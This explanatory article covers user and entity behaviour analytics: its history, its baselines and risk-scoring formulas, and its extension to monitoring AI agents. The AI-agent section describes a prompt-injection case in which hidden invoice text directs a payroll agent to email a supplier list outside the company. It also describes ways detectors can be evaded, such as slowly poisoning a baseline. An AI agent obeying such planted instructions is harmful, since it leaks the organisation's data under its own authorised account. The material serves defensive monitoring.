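# User and entity behaviour analytics: how it works, how it is applied to AI agents, and how well it detects

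## What is user and entity behaviour analytics?

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is a security practice in which software builds a statistical description of how each account, device and program in an organisation normally behaves, compares new activity with it, and ranks the deviations so that people can investigate the most serious first. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the research firm Gartner coined the name in 2015, when the practice expanded from monitoring people's accounts to monitoring machines as well. Vendors sell UEBA on its own but often build it into larger security products. Since 2025, vendors and academic researchers have also applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on an organisation's systems.

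### A stolen password

Suppose an attacker tricks a payroll clerk into typing her password into a fake login page, then uses it the next morning to log in to her employer's network. The login succeeds because the company doesn't ask for a second proof of identity. Over the next hour, the attacker opens several hundred engineering drawings on a shared drive. The clerk's account can read that drive because nobody restricted it, but in four years she has never opened it. The attacker runs no malicious program, and the company's settings allow every step.

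Many real intrusions look like this. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Valid Accounts* (2017) lists more than sixty groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have used real credentials. The Carbanak gang, for instance, used bank employees' credentials to send itself millions of dollars. MITRE adds that some attackers avoid malware once they are inside to make themselves harder to detect.

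The company has a record of the theft in its computer logs, which are time-stamped entries for events such as opening a file or logging in from a particular address. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks, is responsible for reviewing these logs. Nobody can read millions of entries by eye, so the team relies on a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network for security. Whether the SIEM raises an alert about the clerk's account depends on what it compares the entries with.

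### Signatures and anomaly detection

An older and simpler method than behaviour analytics compares activity with a signature or rule, a fixed description of known bad activity, and raises an alert when the two match. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of an email attachment named "freepics.exe", which is characteristic of a known piece of malware. A signature for that name catches every copy of the attachment until the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures therefore work very well against known threats but poorly against new ones. In their basic form, they also examine one event at a time, so they miss attacks made up of several events when no single event is clearly hostile.

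A SIEM can have rules that combine several events, but someone has to think of each combination first. A rule against payroll staff opening engineering drawings would have exposed the theft in the example. But to rely on such rules, the company would need one for every pairing of job and folder, and would have to rewrite them whenever people's work changed.

Anomaly detection describes normal activity and raises an alert when something departs from it by a large enough margin. In NIST's example, web traffic normally takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the administrator gets an alert if the share rises far above that, whatever the cause. The method's main advantage is that it can detect attacks nobody has seen before. But it often produces many false alarms, especially where people's work is varied, and analysts can struggle to work out why a particular alert appeared.

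UEBA is anomaly detection applied to accounts, devices and programs. In practice, it is combined with rules. For example, Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, the documentation for its Sentinel SIEM, includes a sample query for failed logins from a country that is new for the user and uncommon among the user's colleagues. The query is a fixed rule, but its two conditions about the country come from learned descriptions of normal behaviour.

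### From log to analyst

A user, in this setting, is an account that belongs to a person. Logs record what the account did, and they cannot show who was at the keyboard. An entity is anything other than a person whose activity the system profiles: a server, a router, an application, an account that a program uses. (Microsoft applies the word more widely, to users as well.)

For each user or entity, the system builds a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal activity, and compares new activity against it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written in 2024 with partners in eight other countries, recommends that a baseline cover installed software, account behaviour, network traffic and the connections between systems, with particular attention to privileged accounts. According to NIST, building the first baseline typically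 takes days and sometimes weeks.

A second baseline comes from the peer group, a set of similar users or entities. According to Microsoft, Sentinel ranks up to twenty peers for each user based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. The peer group helps with activity that is new for one person but ordinary for the job. When the payroll clerk opens the year-end tax folder for the first time, it looks odd against her own history but routine when compared with what her colleagues do.

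A deviation is a measured difference between new activity and a baseline. Microsoft publishes the list of deviations that Sentinel looks for, each with the number of days of history behind it. Several would apply to the stolen account:

- The account opened a resource for the first time in 180 days.
- The account's peers rarely use that resource, also judged over 180 days.
- The account carried out an unusual burst of similar operations, judged over 7 days.
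- The login came through an internet provider that was new for this user, judged over 30 days.

Sentinel also compares activity with what is usual across the whole organisation. Here that comparison would flag nothing, because the engineers open the drive every day.

Any one of these signs has many innocent explanations, so the system combines them into a risk score that ranks each user or entity for investigation. Sentinel scores individual activities from 0 to 10, with 10 being the most abnormal. Products calculate scores differently, but rare and dangerous behaviour generally counts for more. In IBM's examples, a few failed logins in quick succession produce a low score, and a user who plugs in several USB drives and downloads files in an unusual pattern gets a higher one. A series of low scores over several weeks can reveal a slow attack.

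In the last step, an analyst in the SOC opens the clerk's account near the top of the list, looks at the drawings and the unfamiliar internet provider, and calls her to ask whether she was working on the drawings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says security teams need the authority to ask users about their behaviour, since the user may be the only person who knows whether a login was genuine.

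### The threats it addresses

User and entity behaviour analytics is mainly used to detect stolen accounts. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) bases detection mainly on unusual login patterns, times and places, with settings that each organisation has to adjust for itself. Vendors name three other targets: malicious insiders, who misuse access that their employer granted; lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from machine to machine collecting more powerful credentials; and data theft, which may show up as an unusual volume of downloads, whoever is responsible.

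The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider UEBA against "living off the land", the use of a system's own administrative tools in place of malware. Their main example is Volt Typhoon, a group that has targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021 and relies almost entirely on this technique. The group used a standard Windows utility to copy the database that holds the usernames and hashed passwords of every account in a Windows domain. Because the utility is legitimate, signatures for malicious files would not detect it. The agencies argue that the group's behaviour would still stand out from normal activity.

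UEBA also differs from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors activity on a single laptop or server, often with behavioural methods of its own. Suppose the attacker uses the clerk's account to log in once to each of thirty servers. Each server records one successful login, which is unremarkable. Only a system that follows the account across all thirty can detect the pattern. One of the adjustable settings in MITRE's scheme is the number of different machines a user logs in to within a given time. UEBA and EDR can also support each other. IBM describes a suspicious login that triggers only a minor EDR alert but becomes urgent once UEBA finds the same machine opening confidential files.

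### Harmless anomalies and ordinary-looking attacks

An anomaly can have a legitimate cause, so it does not prove an attack. In Microsoft's *Tutorial* on investigating incidents, a user appears to sign in from New York and London within the same hour. Analysts call this impossible travel, and it is one of the best-known warning signs in the field, but the user may have a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another city. Rare but legitimate work can also trigger alerts. NIST warns that if a monthly maintenance job that moves large files did not run while the system was building its baseline, its next run will probably trigger an alert. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly cautions that any of the suspicious signs it lists, including logins at odd hours and large exports of data, could be legitimate, and that a person has to investigate.

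An attack is also not always an anomaly. An engineer who sells the company's drawings may open the same files at the same hours as she does for her job. If an intruder is already active while the system builds its first baseline, the intrusion becomes part of what counts as normal.

Updating the baseline gives attackers another opening. When people change jobs or companies change software, the lasting change in behaviour, known as concept drift, makes the old baseline wrong. A system can correct for this by continuously adjusting the baseline, but NIST describes how an attacker can exploit these adjustments by starting with small amounts of malicious activity and increasing them so slowly that each increase becomes part of the baseline.

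### Counting hits and false alarms

Because both kinds of error occur, a claim that a product "detects" stolen accounts means little without numbers. Four measures are common, and a made-up example shows how they relate. A detector examines 1,000 accounts on one day, and attackers control ten of them, far more than most organisations would face on an ordinary day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
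|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless accounts | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks, here 8 out of 48, or about 17%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 40 out of 990, or about 4%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 4% rate even though five out of six alerts are wrong, because the rate compares the 40 false alarms with all harmless cases rather than with all alerts.

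An alert budget is the number of false alarms a team can investigate in a day. If this team can manage twenty, the detector currently produces twice as many as it can handle, and the team must raise the score at which an account is flagged. Suppose the stricter setting flags only twenty harmless accounts but also finds only five of the ten attacks. Recall within the budget is then 50%, which is the fairer figure to compare with a rival product's result at the same budget. NIST observes that in most cases reducing one kind of error increases the other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team with too many false alarms misses real incidents or responds to them late.

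### AI agents and their vocabulary

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. The payroll department might use one to read invoices from a mailbox, check them against the supplier database and prepare the payments. Each action on an outside system, such as reading an email or querying the database, is a tool call. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's steps in one run, including its tool calls and their results. It serves many of the same purposes for an agent as logs do for a person's account.

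The agent needs credentials to reach the mailbox and the database. It may have a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that software uses instead of a person. Backup programs and web servers had such identities long before AI agents existed, and some products already profile them. Microsoft, for example, builds baselines for both human and non-human identities in the logs of Amazon's cloud service. The agent may instead use delegated credentials, which give it the access rights of the person it acts for. The logs may then record the agent's actions under the clerk's name.

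Attackers can use AI agents to carry out an intrusion. In a breach of Mexican government systems that MITRE includes among its cases, the attacker had Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, log in to the victims' machines with stolen credentials. Attackers can also take over a victim's own agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. An invoice might contain white text on a white background instructing the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address. If the agent complies, it sends the email from its own account, using a mailbox and a database it is authorised to use. Agent behaviour analytics, the extension of UEBA to AI agents, has to distinguish that email from the agent's ordinary work.

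## Where did the practice come from?

Security researchers proposed comparing computer users with their own past behaviour 35 years before Gartner coined the term UEBA. One of the earliest proposals is *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), by the consultant James P. Anderson. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, later developed the idea into a formal model and then working software.

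### James Anderson's 1980 report

The customer's mainframe computers already kept an audit trail, a record of who ran which jobs and when. Such records were mainly for billing and accounting, and most of the customer's audit reports went to data-processing staff. Anderson argued that security officers could use the same records to find misuse. He expected the records to become more important as access controls improved, because controls that stop people without permission can't stop authorised users from using their access to excess.

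Anderson described three kinds of internal intruder, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- **The masquerader** uses another person's name and password. The computer treats him as the legitimate user, but his activity comes on top of the real user's, so it may show up as odd hours, unusual files or too much data. The thief with the payroll clerk's password is a masquerader.
- **The legitimate user** abuses access that the employer granted. The records may look normal unless she copies a great deal or opens files unrelated to her job. Anderson doubted that any statistical method could catch someone who printed Snoopy calendars or extracted two extra records.
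- **The clandestine user** takes control of the operating system and can stop it from recording what he does. Anderson saw almost no chance of finding him in the audit trail unless he also behaved like one of the other two.

To find masqueraders, a security officer needed a description of each user's normal activity. One of Anderson's tests counted logins in each hour of the day. If A is the user's usual count for an hour and B is the count on a new day, the score adds up the squared differences:

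score = (A₁ − B₁)² + (A₂ − B₂)² + … + (A₂₄ − B₂₄)²

Anderson tried this on five users, comparing two days about twenty days apart. The scores were 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and he expected a sensible cut-off to flag only the two highest. A high score could mean a masquerader or just a person with irregular habits. Anderson conceded that login times are uninformative for someone who regularly works at all hours.

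Another test used quantities such as connection time and the amount of data read. Anderson's prototype grouped sessions that used exactly the same files, then reported any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the group's mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. He described this as the outer five per cent, but for data that follow a bell curve it is about one per cent. Even at that rate, a site with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get roughly 100 reports daily.

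The prototype also reported any session that used a combination of files it had not seen before. Microsoft's Sentinel applies a similar test when it flags the first use of a resource in 180 days. Anderson's program ran only once a day. He assumed that a security office would follow 50 to 100 people at a time because storing everyone's history would take too much space.

### Denning's model

SRI International began its own research in 1983 with audit data from the US government's IBM mainframes. According to SRI's history of the work, the researchers found that they could tell users apart by their behaviour. They estimated that they could use their statistics to shrink the audit trail by a factor of 100 and still detect intrusion attempts with high accuracy.

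Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann developed a general model at SRI in 1984 and 1985, and Denning published it in 1987 as *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She designed it to work on any computer system and against any type of intrusion. The model has six parts, all with close equivalents in current products.

| Part | Meaning in Denning's model | Equivalent in UEBA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whoever or whatever starts an action, usually a user | User or entity |
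| Object | The file, program or device that the action affects | Resource |
| Audit record | The subject, action, object, any error, resources used and time | Log entry |
| Profile | A statistical description of how a subject normally uses an object | Baseline |
| Anomaly record | The abnormal event, its time and the profile it departed from | Deviation |
| Activity rule | An instruction to update a profile, test for an anomaly or write a report | Detection and update logic |

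In the stolen-password example, the clerk's account is the subject and an engineering drawing is the object. When the thief opens the drawing, the computer writes an audit record. An activity rule compares the record with the clerk's profile, finds no earlier use of that drive and creates an anomaly record for a security officer to examine. Denning also allowed profiles for groups of subjects, an early form of the peer group.

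Denning described five types of statistical test:

- A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of failed passwords in a few minutes.
- The distance of a value from its mean, measured in standard deviations.
- Combinations of several measurements that are unusual together, even if each is normal separately.
- The probability of one type of event following another.
- The order, timing and size of events over a longer period.

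For the test based on the mean, she relied on Chebyshev's inequality instead of assuming a bell curve. Under this theorem, at most 1/d² of the values in any distribution with a finite standard deviation can lie d or more standard deviations from the mean. The limit is 6.25% at four standard deviations and about 15% at Anderson's 2.58, where a bell curve would give 1%. Because these are only upper limits, a team still has to measure the false alarms on its own data.

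Current products have added a risk score, which they calculate with newer methods. Denning's model included rules for reviewing anomaly records together, but it did not prescribe a single score for each user. Denning left open whether the approach would detect real intrusions and whether anyone could distinguish an intruder's anomalies from harmless ones.

### IDES and NIDES

SRI implemented the model in the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES). The first prototype, finished in 1985, monitored some users on one SRI computer as they worked. By 1988 a team under Teresa Lunt had extended it to every user on that computer and added an expert system, a set of rules that specialists wrote to recognise known attacks.

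Between 1992 and 1994, SRI rebuilt the software as NIDES. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) describes a statistical part and a rule-based part that examined the same audit records. The statistical part kept a profile for each user, updated it regularly and gradually discarded old data, so the profile followed changes in the user's habits. The rule-based part came with 39 rules. A third component, the resolver, compared the results and removed duplicate alarms, because a single unusual action could generate hundreds of audit records and set off an alarm for each.

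SRI delivered NIDES to more than thirty sites, many of them US government agencies. It was still a prototype, and Debra Anderson and colleagues described introducing it into users' everyday environments as the next step. SRI also customised the software for the FBI's case-management system and installed several versions at FBI headquarters for evaluation, but the FBI version never went beyond test environments. SRI International's history attributes this to a tendency to trust insiders with security clearances, even if they are not trustworthy.

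IDES and NIDES also needed many profiles in a large organisation, and because they focused on individual users, they were poorly suited to detecting attacks that spread across networks. In a related project called Safeguard, SRI profiled programs instead, to detect one program disguised as another. The software found 101 of 130 simulated disguises, a recall of 78%, with a false positive rate of 1.3%. A program does a narrower range of things than a person, so these figures are weak evidence of how well NIDES would have detected a stolen account.

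### Insider cases and government money

Insiders are hard to stop because they need access to do their jobs. Lunt (1988) wrote in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* that no combination of technologies could prevent legitimate users from abusing their authority, which left auditing as the last line of defence.

Two cases made this urgent for the US military. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks. Manning was authorised to use the networks that held them, so access controls offered little protection.

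DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a detection programme in *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010). It had explained its reasons in an earlier announcement, quoted in Dark Reading's *DARPA Developing Tech To Stop Insider Threats* (2010). After each incident in which a soldier became violent or a trusted insider turned malicious, the agency wrote, "we wonder why we didn't see it coming". ADAMS cost $35 million and ran from 2011 to August 2014.

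DARPA wanted researchers to find signs of three changes: a healthy soldier becoming homicidal or suicidal, an innocent insider becoming malicious, and a government employee abusing access to share classified information. The first is much harder to find in computer records than a stolen password, because it requires inferring a change in a person's state of mind. According to DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales*, a later summary of the programme, anomalies would prompt the collection of further information rather than serve as proof.

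The best-known ADAMS project was PRODIGAL, short for Proactive Discovery of Insider Threats Using Graph Analysis and Learning. *Analyzing Data To Pinpoint Rogue Insiders* (2011) gives the project's budget as $9 million over two years. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor, led the work with four universities. The team wanted to detect people who drifted towards betrayal over several years in organisations where everyone was already trusted. McCaney (2011) reported in *System would monitor feds for signs they're 'breaking bad'* that the planned system could scan up to 250 million text messages, emails and file transfers a day. It would pass only the five most serious cases each day to counterintelligence analysts.

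An early version detected some types of threat in a demonstration in October 2011, according to Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011). The team then ran a more realistic test on records of employees' real computer activity, described in *Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database of computer usage activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013). A separate red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, inserted malicious behaviour into the data so that the researchers had known attacks to look for among ordinary work.

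In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues later tested whether the prototype could find types of attack its developers had not anticipated. They gave it no information about which attacks the data contained or when the attacks took place. The prototype combined the results of many detectors over eight months of activity and found a wide variety of the inserted attacks. In a test over sixteen months, the combination performed within five per cent of the best individual detectors.

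That comparison matters because a security team can't know in advance which detector will suit the next attack. But it is only relative, so a combination can come close to the best detector and still raise far too many false alarms. The attacks were also realistic but invented, so the experiments could not show whether PRODIGAL would have identified Hasan or Manning.

Another ADAMS team, at the University of Maryland, built a system to identify malicious users within a network. According to its final report of May 2015, the team tested its methods on public data, including records of vandals on Wikipedia and disruptive users of the discussion site Slashdot. Those users were easier to study than spies because they acted in public and others had often already identified them, but this also made them less similar to spies.

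The government kept funding research on the problem after ADAMS ended. In June 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, opened the *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) Program* (2015).

### Gartner names a market

By 2014 several companies were selling software that profiled employees' accounts. In August of that year, Gartner gave the products a common name in its *Market Guide for User Behavior Analytics*. Gartner added "entity" to the name in 2015, which extended the category to devices, applications, servers and data. The broader category included activity that no one could tie to a particular person, such as a server contacting an unfamiliar machine.

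Researchers had described this wider scope before Gartner added it to its market category. *A Real-Time Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES)*, by Gilham, Neumann and colleagues, described software that monitored groups, remote computers and entire systems as well as individual users. In 1995 Debra Anderson and colleagues proposed using NIDES to profile computers, trusted programs and networks too.

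User behaviour analytics in security goes back to at least 1980, when Anderson was profiling computer users with records that existed for accounting. SRI followed in 1983 with government audit data. Neither drew on marketing in the work described here. Johna Till Johnson of the consultancy Nemertes Research has written that user behaviour analytics first developed to help companies understand and predict what customers buy. Businesses did study customers' habits, and the products of the 2010s may have borrowed tools from that work, but her claim is wrong if it means that security teams took the basic idea from advertisers.

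### From separate product to SIEM feature

Early behaviour analytics products usually ran alongside a SIEM and analysed many of the same logs. Customers therefore paid for two systems, and analysts had to switch between them to investigate one alert. SIEM vendors wanted the better detection methods that behaviour analytics vendors had, and those vendors wanted direct access to the SIEM data.

The SIEM and behaviour analytics markets merged as vendors in each moved into the other. Splunk, a SIEM vendor, bought the behaviour analytics start-up Caspida in 2015. Exabeam started with behaviour analytics that worked alongside other companies' SIEMs, then launched its own SIEM, and in 2024 it merged with LogRhythm, an older SIEM vendor. Microsoft built UEBA into Sentinel as a feature that customers can switch on.

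The consolidation continued in September 2025, when Splunk, by then part of Cisco, announced a premium edition of its SIEM that included UEBA and tools for automating responses to alerts. Separate UEBA products are still sold in 2026, but buyers are now likely to get UEBA as one function of a larger platform. Its contribution is harder to measure there, because a single alert may depend on a learned baseline, a fixed rule and information from other security tools.

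## How does a system learn what is normal and score what is not?

Before a system can compare anyone with a baseline, it must work out which log entries belong to the same person and what to measure in them. After the comparison, it must decide whether many small deviations together warrant an alert.

Vendors usually publish only part of their scoring formulas. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives a fuller description, based on eleven types of detection system that processed the same logs from a simulated company. The company, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems, had 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 log entries a day. A simulation can show how the parts of a detector work together, but detection rates in a real company could be very different.

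### Joining accounts and devices

One person's activity appears in the logs under several identifiers. A sales manager might have one username for email and another for the customer database, while the network equipment records only her laptop's address. If the system treats these as three unrelated entities, it can't connect a strange login with a large download from the same laptop.

Canale's software joins them using identifiers that log entries share, such as a device number, and lookup tables. One table, the device inventory, lists each device's owner. When a detector flags something on the manager's laptop, the software looks up the owner and adds the evidence to her account as well.

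Canale removed the inventory to test how much it mattered. False alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day, while recall barely changed. Without the inventory, the system treated each employee's laptop and account as separate entities, each with half the evidence, and both could raise alerts. Incomplete logs had a smaller effect, with false alarms rising from 31 to 38 a day when 30% of the shared identifiers were missing.

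In real deployments, the system's copy of directory data can also be out of date. According to Microsoft, Sentinel copies job titles, managers and group memberships from the company's directory. It usually picks up a change to a user's record within 15 to 30 minutes, and it repeats the full copy every 14 days. But if someone renames a group with more than 100 members, the members' records can keep the old name until another change triggers an update.

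Some entities still have several identifiers after this matching. Google Cloud's *Risk Analytics overview* describes software that attaches the risk score to the most reliable identifier available.

### Choosing features

A feature is a measurable property of activity, such as the number of files an account downloads in a day. Sentinel tracks seven main properties of an event: the action, application, browser, country, device, internet provider and resource. For each one, it checks whether the value is new or uncommon for the user, uncommon among the user's peers, or new or uncommon for the whole organisation.

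Detectors can't find an attack that leaves no trace in the chosen features. Canale's first baselines measured how much data programs read from file storage, but not how many rows they read from databases. Every method that kept false alarms to a manageable number missed a thief who copied an entire database table.

Canale then added baselines for the rows each account read from each table and for the data copied between sites. With these, the recommended system found 29 of 39 thefts it had previously missed, and the new baselines raised no false alarms of their own. Canale designed them after seeing which thefts the system missed, so this result doesn't show that a team would think of the right baselines before an attack.

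### The learning period

The system needs examples of normal activity before it can score anything. Microsoft says its machine-learning rules for particular types of event typically train for 7 to 21 days. Canale used only 12 hours for the main simulation, which would be too short for most real companies because it can't cover both a weekday and a weekend, let alone the end of a month.

Sentinel recalculates a user's baseline each time it needs one. The window of recent history it uses depends on the feature.

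A window that is too short can make a yearly habit look new. A payroll clerk who opens the year-end tax folder every January has not opened it within the 180-day window for resources, so the test treats each January as her first time. A longer window would fix this, but it would also keep habits from a job she left months ago.

### First-time events

The simplest detector keeps a list of combinations it has already seen, such as a user and a server, and flags any new one. It works well when a thief uses a stolen account to explore systems the owner has never used. It misses an insider who steals files she opens every day. It also flags only a user's first visit to a server, because it then adds that pair to the list.

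First-time alerts also have many innocent causes, such as an employee joining a new project or the company replacing an old database server. Lin (2017), in *First-time Access to an Asset*, an article for the vendor Exabeam, called the high number of false positives from these alerts an "open secret" among analytics practitioners.

Peer groups can reduce the problem. Exabeam later described a method that uses the systems a user's peers have accessed to predict which systems the user will access for the first time, so the software can discount expected first accesses.

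Microsoft says Sentinel gives smaller groups more weight when it ranks a user's peers, so two people who share a twelve-person tax group are closer peers than two who share only the all-staff mailing list. But when users are compared with their peers, a thief's activity looks normal if he uses a clerk's account to open files that her colleagues often open.

### Z-scores

First-time detectors work with yes-or-no facts. For quantities, such as downloads or bytes sent, many systems use a z-score, which is the test based on the mean in Denning's model:

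z = (new value − average) / standard deviation

A z-score test detects sudden increases in something the account already does, but it won't catch a thief who stays within the normal range. If an account averages 40 downloads a day with a standard deviation of 12, a thief who downloads 60 files in a day produces a z-score of only 1.7.

Many quantities also vary with the time of day. In Canale's simulation, nightly backups increased the data copied between sites to about 30 times its daytime level. A baseline that mixed all hours raised false alarms about the backups. It also found only 2 of 14 malicious copying spikes, because the backups had widened the normal range. A baseline that compared each hour with the same hour on other days found 7 of the 14.

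### Isolation Forest

A z-score measures one quantity at a time, but an attack may involve several that are each only slightly unusual. The Isolation Forest algorithm analyses them together. It picks a feature at random, picks a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values, and splits the data in two. It then splits each part the same way until every point is alone, which produces a tree of splits. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits, so the algorithm gives the highest scores to the points that need the fewest on average across many random trees.

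Canale described each hour of an entity's activity with measurements such as the number of different actions, the number of refused requests, the bytes moved and the share of events outside 07:00 to 20:00. The detector flagged hours that scored higher than 99.5% of the training hours for the same type of entity. This cut-off produces false alarms even when behaviour has not changed since training. If 200 people are each active for eight hours a day, the detector will flag about eight harmless hours every day.

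Canale's version also compared each person with everyone else rather than with their own past behaviour. It may therefore flag an unusually busy engineer every day and miss a quiet clerk whose account suddenly behaves like an engineer's. The detector found fewer attacks when Canale made the simulated employees less alike. Its alerts are also difficult to explain to an analyst, because each score comes from many random splits rather than a single measurement.

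### Sequence models

Sequence models detect actions that occur in an unusual order. Suppose a sales manager normally opens the customer database, searches for a name and reads one record. If her account searches for a name and then changes the database's export settings, the model can flag the change because it rarely follows a search, even if each action is familiar on its own.

Canale's model reduces each log entry to its source, action, outcome and a detail such as the application. It counts which entries follow each pair of consecutive entries. Once a pair has occurred at least 20 times, the model flags any next entry that is not among the ten most likely. An intruder can therefore avoid being flagged by starting with actions too rare to have reached that count, although a detector for first-time events may catch them.

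The model also ignores the time between events. Infected laptops often contact an attacker's server at regular intervals (about every 80 seconds in this simulation), but the model gives the same score whether or not the contacts are regular. It still caught many of these infections because the events came in an unusual order. Ordinary work also produces many rare sequences, and this model raised more false alarms than any other detector Canale tested.

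### Graph models

A graph represents people, devices, servers and files as points, with a line between any two that interact. Some graph models learn which new lines are likely and flag the unlikely ones. For example, they could flag a payroll account that connects to an engineering server when nothing else links the two departments.

Canale trained a neural network to do this, but in the simulation and two outside datasets, it ranked attackers' connections less accurately than a simple count of how many connections each point already had. Canale's explanation is that attackers' new connections are often plausible in themselves and stand out mainly because they involve something few others use. Canale tested only one design, so other graph models could do better.

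Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar (2026), in *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs*, proposed a model that groups people who use the same directories and raises an anomaly score when their behaviour suddenly becomes less alike. They tested it only on artificial graphs.

### Combining the signals

In Canale's formula, each signal from a detector has a score s between 0 and 1, and the software first reduces this according to f, the number of times a day that the rule behind the signal fires:

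w = s / (1 + f/10)

The result, w, is the signal's weight. A rule that almost never fires keeps its full score. A rule that fires 10 times a day keeps half its score, and one that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth. In the simulation, this weighting reduced false alarms from 290 to 30 a day without reducing recall.

The software then adds the weight to the entity's risk score, r, which starts at 0:

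new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Engineers call this a noisy-OR. If each signal's w were the probability that it came from an attack, and the signals were independent, r would be the probability that at least one of them came from an attack. Every signal raises the score, but the total never exceeds 1.

Signals often aren't independent. A business trip can produce logins from a new country, through a new internet provider and at odd hours, but the formula counts these as three separate pieces of evidence. In a version without the discount for frequent rules, Canale required support from different detectors, not just different rules. This reduced false alarms from 290 to 78 a day, with a small loss of recall.

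The software raises an alert only if r is at least 0.7 and there are either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5. The second condition stops one weak rule from causing an alert by firing repeatedly. For example, four signals from the same rule, each with a weight of 0.3, would bring r to 0.76 but would not cause an alert. After an alert, the software sends no more about that entity for six hours.

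Commercial products use other formulas. Splunk also gives less weight to detections that fire often, but it counts how often they fire both for the entity and across the company. An alert that an administrator triggers every day therefore adds little to her score, but it can still add more to someone else's. Splunk also considers how often each detection has been correct.

Google Cloud takes the highest risk score among an entity's findings and adds a fraction of the sum of the others. It then rescales the results across all entities to a range of 1 to 1,000. One extremely risky entity can therefore lower the scores of other entities, even if their behaviour has not changed.

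A system could instead learn from past attacks how to combine its signals. Canale's learned version ranked attacks better than the formula, but it trained on labelled, simulated attacks. Real companies have few labelled attacks to learn from. Wang, Hallgren and Larson (2024), in *A Graph-based Framework for Reducing False Positives in Authentication Alerts*, describe confirmed examples of malicious logins as extremely scarce.

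### A worked example

In an invented example, a thief has the password of a sales manager who averages 40 downloads a day, with a standard deviation of 12. Today the account makes 88 downloads, which is 4 standard deviations above the average (z = (88 − 40) / 12 = 4). The account also logs in through a new internet provider and opens the product-design drive for the first time.

| Signal | Score (s) | Times the rule fires a day (f) | Weight (w) |
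|---|---|---|---|
| 88 downloads, z = 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 |
| New internet provider | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| First use of the design drive | 0.7 | 2 | 0.58 |

If the signals arrive together, the downloads bring r to 0.40 and the new provider raises it to 1 − (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.55. The design drive then raises it to 1 − (0.45 × 0.42) = 0.81. This score is above 0.7 and several different signals support it, so an alert fires.

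Canale's software also halves the risk every six hours. If the downloads and the new provider come six hours before the design drive, their combined risk of 0.55 falls to 0.275 when the drive signal arrives. The final score is 0.698, just below the limit, so no alert fires. With a gap of five hours, the score would have been 0.71.

How often each rule fires can also decide the outcome. Suppose the company is reorganising its shared drives, and the first-use rule fires 20 times a day instead of twice. The weight of the drive signal falls from 0.58 to 0.23, so r reaches only 0.66 even if all three signals arrive together.

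This weakness was severe in one of Canale's tests. The system normally found 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. When the simulated employees also ran 300 new harmless programs a day, the "never seen before" signal lost most of its weight, and the system found 5% of these attacks.

The score is useful for deciding which account to investigate first, but not for estimating how likely an attack is. A score of 0.81 doesn't mean that the account has an 81% chance of being under attack. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction and what happened, where lower is better. The formula's Brier score was 0.24, and giving every alert a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

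### Spreading risk between linked entities

An attack may leave weak signals on a laptop, an account and a server, none strong enough to trigger an alert alone. Canale's graph version passes 40% of each signal's weight to directly linked entities. If the design-drive signal belonged to the manager's laptop, it would add about 0.23 to her account's risk.

Some entities, such as the company's email server, have links to almost everyone. If risk spread through them, one infected laptop could make hundreds of employees look suspicious. Canale therefore stopped risk from passing through anything with more than 150 links. Lowering the limit to 50 reduced false alarms from 633 to 368 a day in a version without the discount for frequent rules, but it also missed more attacks.

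### How long suspicion should last

If scores did not decay over time, an employee's unusual but harmless actions would add up until they triggered an alert. Canale tested half-lives from one to 24 hours. The 24-hour half-life produced 120 false alarms a day, compared with about 10 for the one-hour half-life.

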